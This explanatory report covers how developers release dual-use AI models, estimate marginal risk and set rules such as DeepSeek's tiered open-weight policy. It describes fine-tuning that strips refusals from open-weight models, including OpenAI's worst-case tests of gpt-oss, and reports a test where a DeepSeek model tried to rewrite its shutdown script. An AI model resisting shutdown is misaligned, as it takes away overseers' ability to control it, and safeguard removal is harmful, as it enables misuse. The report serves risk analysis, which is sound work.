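# Releasing dual-use AI models, in whole or in part

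## What parts of an AI model can be released or held back?

A dual-use AI model is one that is useful for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. A system that reads text aloud in any voice can narrate audiobooks, but it can also help a fraudster impersonate a bank customer over the phone. Language models that write software, image generators and models that design proteins are also dual-use, and their developers have to decide what to publish, to whom and in what form. A model consists of several parts that a developer can publish or keep separately, and a developer can also let people use a model without giving them any of its parts, so the labels "open" and "closed" that people often use don't cover all the options.

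### The parts of a speech model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. What a network does depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training software sets these numbers by running the network on an example, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over an enormous number of examples.

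Training is the expensive part of producing an AI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of the larger of these two language models at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 240 years for a single chip. The finished model runs on one such chip, so anyone who has the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, also costs little by comparison, and people use it to adapt a model to a new language or job.

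Larger systems often contain several networks with separate jobs. The French company Mistral describes one such system in *Voxtral TTS* (2026). Given a text and a short recording of somebody's voice, the system uses three steps to read the text aloud in that voice.

An encoder first turns the recording into a compact code. One second of sound at this quality is 24,000 numbers. The encoder splits it into 12.5 frames of 1,920 numbers each and describes every frame with 37 tokens, which are choices from fixed lists. One token comes from a list of 8,192 and carries roughly what the speaker is saying. The other 36 have 21 possible values each and carry how it sounds. The code therefore needs 12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits per second, compared with 384,000 for an ordinary 16-bit recording.

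A generator, the component that produces new material, then continues from that code. In this system it consists of two networks. The main one has 3.4 billion weights, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), and works much like a language model. It takes the voice tokens followed by the text, and chooses the content token for each frame of new speech in turn. For each frame, a smaller network with 390 million weights turns random noise into the 36 tokens for the sound. A decoder then turns the finished code back into audio. The encoder and decoder together have only 300 million weights.

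Mistral also used networks in training that users never need. Eight of them only judged whether a piece of audio was a real recording or the decoder's reconstruction, and their internal measurements helped bring the reconstructions closer to real sound. Such a network is a scorer, meaning it judges items without producing them. Detectors of synthetic speech, classifiers that flag abusive text and programs that predict whether a molecule is toxic are also scorers. Mistral made the main network by training Ministral 3B, its own finished text model, further on speech.

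### What a developer can publish

The weights of each of these networks can be stored in a separate file, and a developer can release or hold back much else besides. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts into three overlapping groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and any ability to send it requests. The second helps outsiders judge its risks, and includes the training data, the record of how the developer chose them, and evaluation results. The third helps outsiders rebuild it, and includes the technical paper, training code, settings and training logs. The groups overlap because outsiders also need the training data to reproduce a model exactly. The paper rates the third group as high-risk for misuse because people can repurpose it. That seems right for small models, but when training takes millions of chip-hours, publishing these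 materials mainly helps those who can afford the computing.

A developer can also publish only a model's outputs. In 2020 DeepMind released the structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted for proteins of the COVID-19 virus, before it offered biologists any way to run the system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of models called "open source" usually publish the weights but keep the data and training code private, so "open-weight" is the accurate term.

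Solaiman arranges the possibilities along a gradient of six levels, and places each system by the way its developer first released it.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even the news that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Smaller versions, or access for a few, before the rest | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
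| Hosted | A web page or app that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator |
| API | A channel through which other programs send requests to those servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

The list mixes levels of access with staged release, which is a schedule that can end at any of the other levels. Gating, which limits access to approved people, is a separate decision, and Solaiman notes that a developer can gate a download as well as a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues leave staged release out of their version and split API access by whether users may fine-tune the model. They also put BLOOM one step short of fully open because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

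Between 2018 and 2022, the years Solaiman surveyed, large companies moved towards more closed releases. Openly released models have since become much more capable. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that hosting a model offers more than a halfway point between secrecy and publication. A file of weights is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can run. Publishing the file gives people both, while a developer who keeps the file and answers requests gives them only the use of the tool.

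Structured access, Shevlane's term for letting people use a model under limits set by its developer, needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. The developer can vet customers, forbid certain purposes, filter requests, set quotas and give trusted groups more access. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from evading those limits by altering the model or building a copy, for instance by training an imitation on its answers. Without them, use controls do little, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its restrictions.

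In the older approach, developers publish some information and withhold the rest. Shevlane argues against this because no amount of "how to" knowledge permits only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online could use the full chatbot, and the rest could not produce any text. The example gives only limited support for a general objection to withholding parts, because the missing code was generic. A trained network that took rare data and months of computing would be much harder to replace.

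One objection to structured access is that it leaves the decisions with a few companies. Shevlane accepts this in part and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. The reply to the rest of the objection is that publishing weights lets everyone use the technology without giving anyone a say over how others use it. That distinction is fair, but it does little to help a university or small firm that wants to alter a model in a way its host does not allow.

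### What changes when the weights are public

According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), publishing a model's weights lets people customise it in ways the developer didn't plan, leaves the developer unable to control or monitor its use, and lets users run it on their own machines. Much of this is intended. A hospital can use such a model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list wider access, easier customisation and local running alongside the inability to withdraw access or monitor use, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the list. These benefits and drawbacks all arise because users have their own copy of the weights.

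A developer that releases a model for download most clearly loses the ability to recall it. Microsoft published a speech model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later because, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". In August 2026, a user's copy of the largest version of *VibeVoice* was still on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with a note thanking the user whose upload it came from. Takedowns still help somewhat. Bengio and colleagues think they put off many casual users, and NTIA adds that very large models tend to need commercial data centres, which legal demands can target. But neither takedowns nor legal demands to data centres remove copies that people have already saved.

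Publishing a model's weights also removes the ability to monitor its use. A host can read requests, notice a pattern of abuse and close the account, but a publisher cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. Flaws are also harder to fix, because the publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people switch, while a host can fix the model for every user at once.

Developers who release a model's weights can lose its safeguards. They usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it late in development. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning can remove that wrapper. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card for the gpt-oss models that determined attackers could do this, and that it could not then add protections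 or revoke access.

Many people strip the safeguards from open-weight models and publish the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Others had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place. These figures are only a rough measure of scale, because a language model sorted the entries and the figures count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights.

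Hosting a model does not solve all of these problems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counters that the same fine-tuning attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Restricting downloads therefore does not prevent the attack when a company offers that service, although the host can inspect the training data customers send, refuse the job or end the service. Withheld weights can also leak, as happened when Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Withholding still lets a developer publish later, whereas it cannot take back what it has already published.

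### Available and usable

Not everyone can use a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what developers make available from what people can actually use, and attributes the gap to resources, technical usability (interfaces, tools and user skill) and utility, such as the languages a model handles. Even in a compressed form, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight H100 chips, costing about $200,000, and it needed twelve to run at full precision with its longest inputs. The largest models have since become harder to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The weights were released in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026), a page by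 Yotta Labs, which rents out computing power. The smaller gpt-oss model, by contrast, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

A closed model can be easier to use than an open one. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a good chat interface helps everybody use a model, including malicious people with few technical skills. Counts by 10a Labs are consistent with this. New applications built on models without safeguards rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began when such models became easier to install, before the big jump in the number of models, though the timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused it. High hardware costs also protect less than they seem to, since anyone with money can rent the chips, and developers often publish smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

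### Three ways to divide a release

A developer who wants the benefits of wide use with less misuse can limit who gets access, which components are released or which capabilities are available.

A developer can divide access to a model by user, for example by letting vetted researchers download the weights while offering the public a filtered web page. This requires telling users apart and keeping their access separate afterwards. Solaiman warns that approved users can share a password or pass on the weights, and a list of approved specialists will miss people whose work nobody foresaw.

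A developer can release the same files to everyone but withhold one component of the model. Mistral did this with its text-to-speech model Voxtral TTS, whose public weights lack the encoder. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, the preset voices work but attempts to copy a new voice fail. Withholding a component is useful if the harmful use needs it, most of the valuable uses do not, and outsiders cannot easily build a replacement.

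Many dangerous abilities are not stored in separate files that a developer could hold back. A language model's knowledge of viruses sits in the same weights as its knowledge of cooking, so the developer has to separate capabilities within a single network. One method is data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this method, and OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material before training the gpt-oss models. Another method is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a chosen ability. Bengio and colleagues report that unlearning impairs some legitimate uses and that researchers have so far struggled to make it withstand further fine-tuning. A third method is capability localisation, in which a developer trains the model so that the dangerous ability collects in a known part of the weights,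 then deletes that part before publishing the rest.

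## How is the added risk of a release estimated?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model, host it or hold part of it back needs some idea of how much harm publication would add. The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. For example, criminals already send phishing emails and spam filters catch many of them, so the marginal phishing risk of a new open-weight model is only the extra fraud that gets through because of it.

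Both quantities in the subtraction are hard to estimate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The paper uses an example to show why a model should be compared with what is already available. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet, so two researchers can agree on what a model does and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

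Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. Each study dealt with a different misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Studies (of seven) that skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | 0 |
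| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | 2 |
| Existing defences | What already prevents or punishes it, such as spam filters and laws | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those risks and defences | 4 |
| Ease of defence | How far new or better defences could absorb the addition | 1 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the estimate takes for granted | 4 |

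Six of the seven analyses were incomplete, since some covered a step only in part. All of them described a threat, but more than half gave no evidence that open models made it worse. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the added risk to be low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. Attackers already had such tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that hosting the model instead of releasing it would help much, because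 a company's own security staff look for flaws too, and a host can't easily tell staff from attackers.

They reached the opposite judgement about sexual images made without consent. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 of them. Open image models still added considerable risk, because users can adapt them to depict a particular person and then pass the adapted model to people with no technical skill. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. The remaining defences come later, such as platforms taking down the images or the models built to make them.

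The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful. The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once inside. Mythos Preview is a closed model, so the tests don't show how much risk open models add, but an analyst who repeated the six steps today would have to start from a different level of existing risk.

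Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only known threats. It also doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model.

NTIA uses a narrower definition for policy. It counts a risk as marginal only if open weights increase it more than closed weights do, it exceeds the risk from other technology such as search engines, and future releases would raise it beyond what public weights already make possible. The last condition is hard to assess in time because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so their results describe the baseline and reveal little about the next model. NTIA warns that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release.

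### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks each year, and 1.0% succeed with existing tools, which makes 10 successes. A developer publishes a model that raises the success rate to 1.3%, or 13 successes. Defenders also use the model to stop 20% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That leaves 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 successes, so the release adds 0.4 successful attacks a year.

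In general:

added successes = A₁ × p₁ × (1 − d) − A₀ × p₀

Here A is the number of attempts, p is the success rate before defenders respond, and d is the share of successes that defenders stop with the help of the new model. The subscript 0 marks the world without the release, and 1 marks the world with it. Multiplying each term by the average damage per success would express the result as harm.

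The release makes no difference when the two terms are equal, at d = 1 − 10/13, or about 23%. Above that share, the release reduces harm. If defenders stop 30% of attacks, only 9.1 succeed. The release can reduce harm quite easily here because the new model helps defenders against all 13 attacks, including the 10 that would have succeeded anyway.

Small changes to the assumptions can undo this. If the model also tempts more people to try, so that attempts rise to 1,200, there are 15.6 successes before defenders respond, and they have to stop 36% to break even. If attempts don't rise but defenders need six months before they can stop 30%, the first year has 6.5 successes in its first half and 4.55 in its second, or about 11 in all. Each later year has 9.1, so the running total falls below what it would have been without the release after a little over two years. Tse, Galeev and colleagues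 (2026) argue more generally in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open weights lower the net risk only if defences spread faster than the models improve and attackers get hold of them.

The result also depends on what would happen without the release. The figure of 0.4 assumes that nobody would have had the model, but the developer could have hosted it instead. Suppose the hosted model's safeguards kept attackers at a 1.0% success rate while approved defenders used the model to stop 15% of successes. Hosting would then leave 8.5 successes, and publishing would add 1.9 to that. If an equally capable model were already public, the baseline would be 10.4 and the release would add nothing. Each figure is a correct marginal risk for its own baseline, so a developer who reports one without naming the baseline tells readers very little.

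Percentages can also mislead. A 4% rise, such as from 10 to 10.4, could be tolerable for petty fraud but not for engineered epidemics. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, noting that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

Researchers have begun to estimate these quantities for real threats. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate what the risk would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, with a specialist reviewing each scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as ransomware against a small company. It estimates the risk if attackers gain nothing significant from AI, then the risk if all of them use it fully,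 and takes the difference. Not every attacker will use AI fully, so the result is closer to an upper estimate than to a forecast. Crime statistics help with such estimates, but there are hardly any past cases of large biological attacks to count, so estimates there rely much more on how well models do in tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which attackers can alter. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they therefore altered the model as a capable attacker might. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a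 model from scratch.

OpenAI made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused, and further versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It compared these with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. For the biology comparison, it used a copy of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards.

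OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An altered gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 would therefore be below High.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
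| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
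| Hacking puzzles at professional level | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The published model scored zero on the written questions about biological attacks because it refused to answer them. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Extra training for hacking made little difference, and the small gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error.

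Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison overstates how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than other open-weight models, because the researchers altered only their own model and measured the others below their worst case. The comparison with o3 understates the added risk. The researchers used a copy of o3 without refusals, which assumes that an attacker could get past every control OpenAI has as its host. A slightly weaker model may still be more useful to a criminal if it can be downloaded.

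Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for measuring gpt-oss against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI on the four outside tests, but OpenAI made the decision itself. The article adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

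### When each release raises the baseline

Wallace and colleagues qualify their result by warning that if developers look only at marginal risk, a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out. Suppose a release may raise the risk by at most 10% over what is already available. Starting from the invented 10 successful attacks a year, five releases that each add the full 10% would take the total to 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 and 16.1. The total would have risen by 61% even though every release obeyed the rule. After ten releases, it would be about 2.6 times the starting level.

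This is the main objection to marginal risk, and the arithmetic is hard to dispute. It applies especially to open weights, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Since nobody can recall them, each release becomes permanently part of the baseline for the next one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek now uses the strongest downloadable model as one of its benchmarks for publishing weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and that benchmark also rises whenever a stronger model is released.

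Defenders of the practice can reply that refusing to publish something already available protects nobody, which is sometimes true but rests on several assumptions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines such assumptions in a related practice. At least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that took competitors' models into account, which in practice could let a company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Total misuse stays the same in that case only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, also tends to grow with the number of people who use any of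 the models.

They add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require as a minimum that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. None of the five 10% steps would pass that test. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral case more bluntly. Its author agrees that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it for something that puts everyone's life at risk.

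A fixed threshold avoids the creeping rise. Suppose the limit for this kind of attack is 13 successes a year, however far the baseline has moved. The first two releases pass, and the third fails because it would take the total to 13.3, even though it is no bigger a step than the others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. A milder remedy is to keep measuring from the same starting point, such as the technology of 2023, which would at least make the 61% rise visible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds developers inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and recommends that they state whether it does.

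But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed threshold could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the invented example, a cautious developer withholds the third model and a rival publishes an equivalent the next month. The total still reaches 13.3, and the cautious developer's users have gone without the model for little gain in safety, depending on how long the delay lasted and what it was worth. The first two releases have also used 2.1 of the 3 successes allowed above the starting level, which raises the question of who may use the rest.

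The threshold is also hard to set and to keep. Setting it requires an estimate of absolute risk, which Williams and colleagues note is much harder to get than a comparison, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. An old threshold may become too strict if society's defences improve, so Tse and colleagues want the threshold to take those defences into account. But developers who can revise a threshold can also loosen it for worse reasons. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later versions of developers' safety frameworks, records one developer that changed its response to a finding of "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its change log.

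The two approaches work better together. A ceiling on total risk keeps small increases from adding up indefinitely, and marginal comparisons below the ceiling avoid restricting models that add very little risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both kinds of risk, and Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Neither approach can work well across the industry while each company calculates risk in its own way, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers share no common baseline.

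### What capability tests miss

Most estimates of the added risk depend on test scores, and a score reflects the tools, instructions and time that the testers gave the model. Users of published weights can keep trying for years with better tools and instructions.

Time and computing power have the best-documented effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how the results of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) change with the number of tokens, or units of text, they may process. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

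AISI also measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, counted in human working time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours on hacking tasks. Newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may understate a new model's ability by more than it understated the previous model's. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

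Open weights stay the same after release, but the price of running them falls, so attacks that are too expensive on the day of release can become affordable later. Wallace and colleagues found only a modest effect for gpt-oss. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at a professional hacking puzzle to have a 75% chance of solving it. They considered that many attempts feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws in private, but probably a deterrent for anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. AISI's results suggest that later models will need fewer attempts.

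Better tools are harder to anticipate, because a developer who tests a model in 2026 cannot try the software that people will write for it in 2028. Wallace and colleagues gave their model only a basic browser and a terminal for running commands, and they acknowledge that other researchers have got better results from systems that keep track of progress and divide work among several agents. Most of the model's failures in hacking tests came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, and few came from gaps in its knowledge of security. Software built around a model can often correct such weaknesses.

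Prompting also affects how capable a model appears in testing. Every model in the gpt-oss tests scored zero on the simulated networks until the researchers supplied hints. A user expert enough to supply similar hints will get more out of a model than its unaided score suggests, but a novice won't. Tse and colleagues therefore separate ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to the model developer's. They note that the strongest groups can help the weakest by publishing altered models, and conclude that developers should judge open weights by the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract from them.

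Tests can also exaggerate danger. AISI cautions that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because they lack some security features. The biology tests for gpt-oss mostly used harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and someone who can troubleshoot a procedure on paper may still fail in the laboratory. These overestimates don't reliably cancel out the underestimates. Real networks and laboratories will probably remain harder than the tests, but the advantages from time, tools and prompting grow after the release. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for open weights, so that evaluation results trigger concern at a lower level of capability than they would for a hosted model.

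## What rules decide whether weights are published?

Developers make most decisions about publishing weights under policies they write themselves. Laws in Europe and California require large developers to have such a policy and follow it, but largely leave them to judge whether a particular model is safe to publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek has written unusually specific rules for open weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks (risks of very large-scale harm).

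The status of that document is uncertain. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 that relied on copies other people had saved, the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December. DeepSeek may not have abandoned the policy, but it may still change the details.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, and treats the decision as a choice of how to release a model and under what conditions. It assesses hosted access and downloadable weights separately, so approval for the website or API does not carry over to the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out. The policy didn't close any existing model.

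It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Earlier evaluations also covered the first two. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large populations, or swaying people who make major decisions. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

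| Tier | Strength in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without the service's filters, consideration of staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
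| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that the developer commits never to cross. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework describes each danger by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. The safety margin at L3 is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards.

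DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the steps DeepSeek may take, including pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability.

### An imagined model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and wants to publish its weights. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more dangerous capabilities. The real process would be less mechanical because it relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews notes.

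| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 48 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 65 | L1 |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also stresses. The result for manipulation alone puts the model under the L3 rule, even though its average score of 55 is well below the leading closed model's 71. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless it documents a safety margin for manipulation, but it could still approve the model for its website.

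Suppose the analysis finds too little margin and DeepSeek retrains the model until its manipulation score falls to 66. Manipulation and cyberattacks would then both be at L2, and the company would have to carry out a red-line analysis in both areas, put safeguards in place, consider releasing in stages and get the committee's approval.

Now suppose that, before the committee meets, another company publishes a model that scores 65 for cyberattacks and 68 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model in all four areas, so it is rated L1 in each. DeepSeek can publish it under ordinary procedures, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although the model is as dangerous as before.

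Critics of marginal risk worry about this rising baseline. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses the problem. It requires risk estimates to record what a release adds both by itself and cumulatively, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. The red lines at L2 and L3 also stay fixed when a competitor publishes something stronger. But L1 releases are exempt from the red lines, so a long series of individually unremarkable releases is never checked against them. The exemption is reasonable while open-weight models as a group are well below the red lines, but it becomes hard to defend once the strongest of them gets close.

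The L3 boundary also moves, because it depends on what the leading closed models can do. Each time those models improve, a DeepSeek model must reach a higher level before the strictest rule applies.

### Testing without the service's safeguards

A downloaded model comes without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company says it will test every model it plans to publish with the filters switched off, in all four risk areas.

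DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reported that in one test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. A company that tested only its hosted service would have found less than a third of the unfiltered rate.

The test that DeepSeek describes switches off the filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. It is therefore closer to what a casual user would get than to what an attacker could get by fine-tuning the model, an attack that OpenAI simulated on gpt-oss.

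*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that can deceive and is inclined to. This difference matters for a hosted model. Once the weights are public, however, users can train the model to do what it was previously disinclined to do, so its capability should count for more than its tendencies in the decision to publish.

At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which is sensible for the same reason. Removing dangerous material from the training data could be one such safeguard. Licence terms are much weaker. DeepSeek says its licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the policy, but it has released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use the files for any purpose. Even a stricter licence would mainly deter people who worry about being sued.

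### Who approves a release

DeepSeek can publish L2 or L3 weights only if its ethics committee approves. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. The policy also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

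That separation helps, but the final decision stays inside a company that gains users and prestige from publishing strong models. DeepSeek says it will use the model card, the document that accompanies each release, to confirm that it carried out the evaluation, summarise the results and give its reasons for publishing. It doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin at L3. If that analysis stays internal, outsiders can't tell whether the margin is large or tiny. 刘 also doubts whether companies will follow their own safety rules when the rules conflict with commercial interests.

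### How other companies decide

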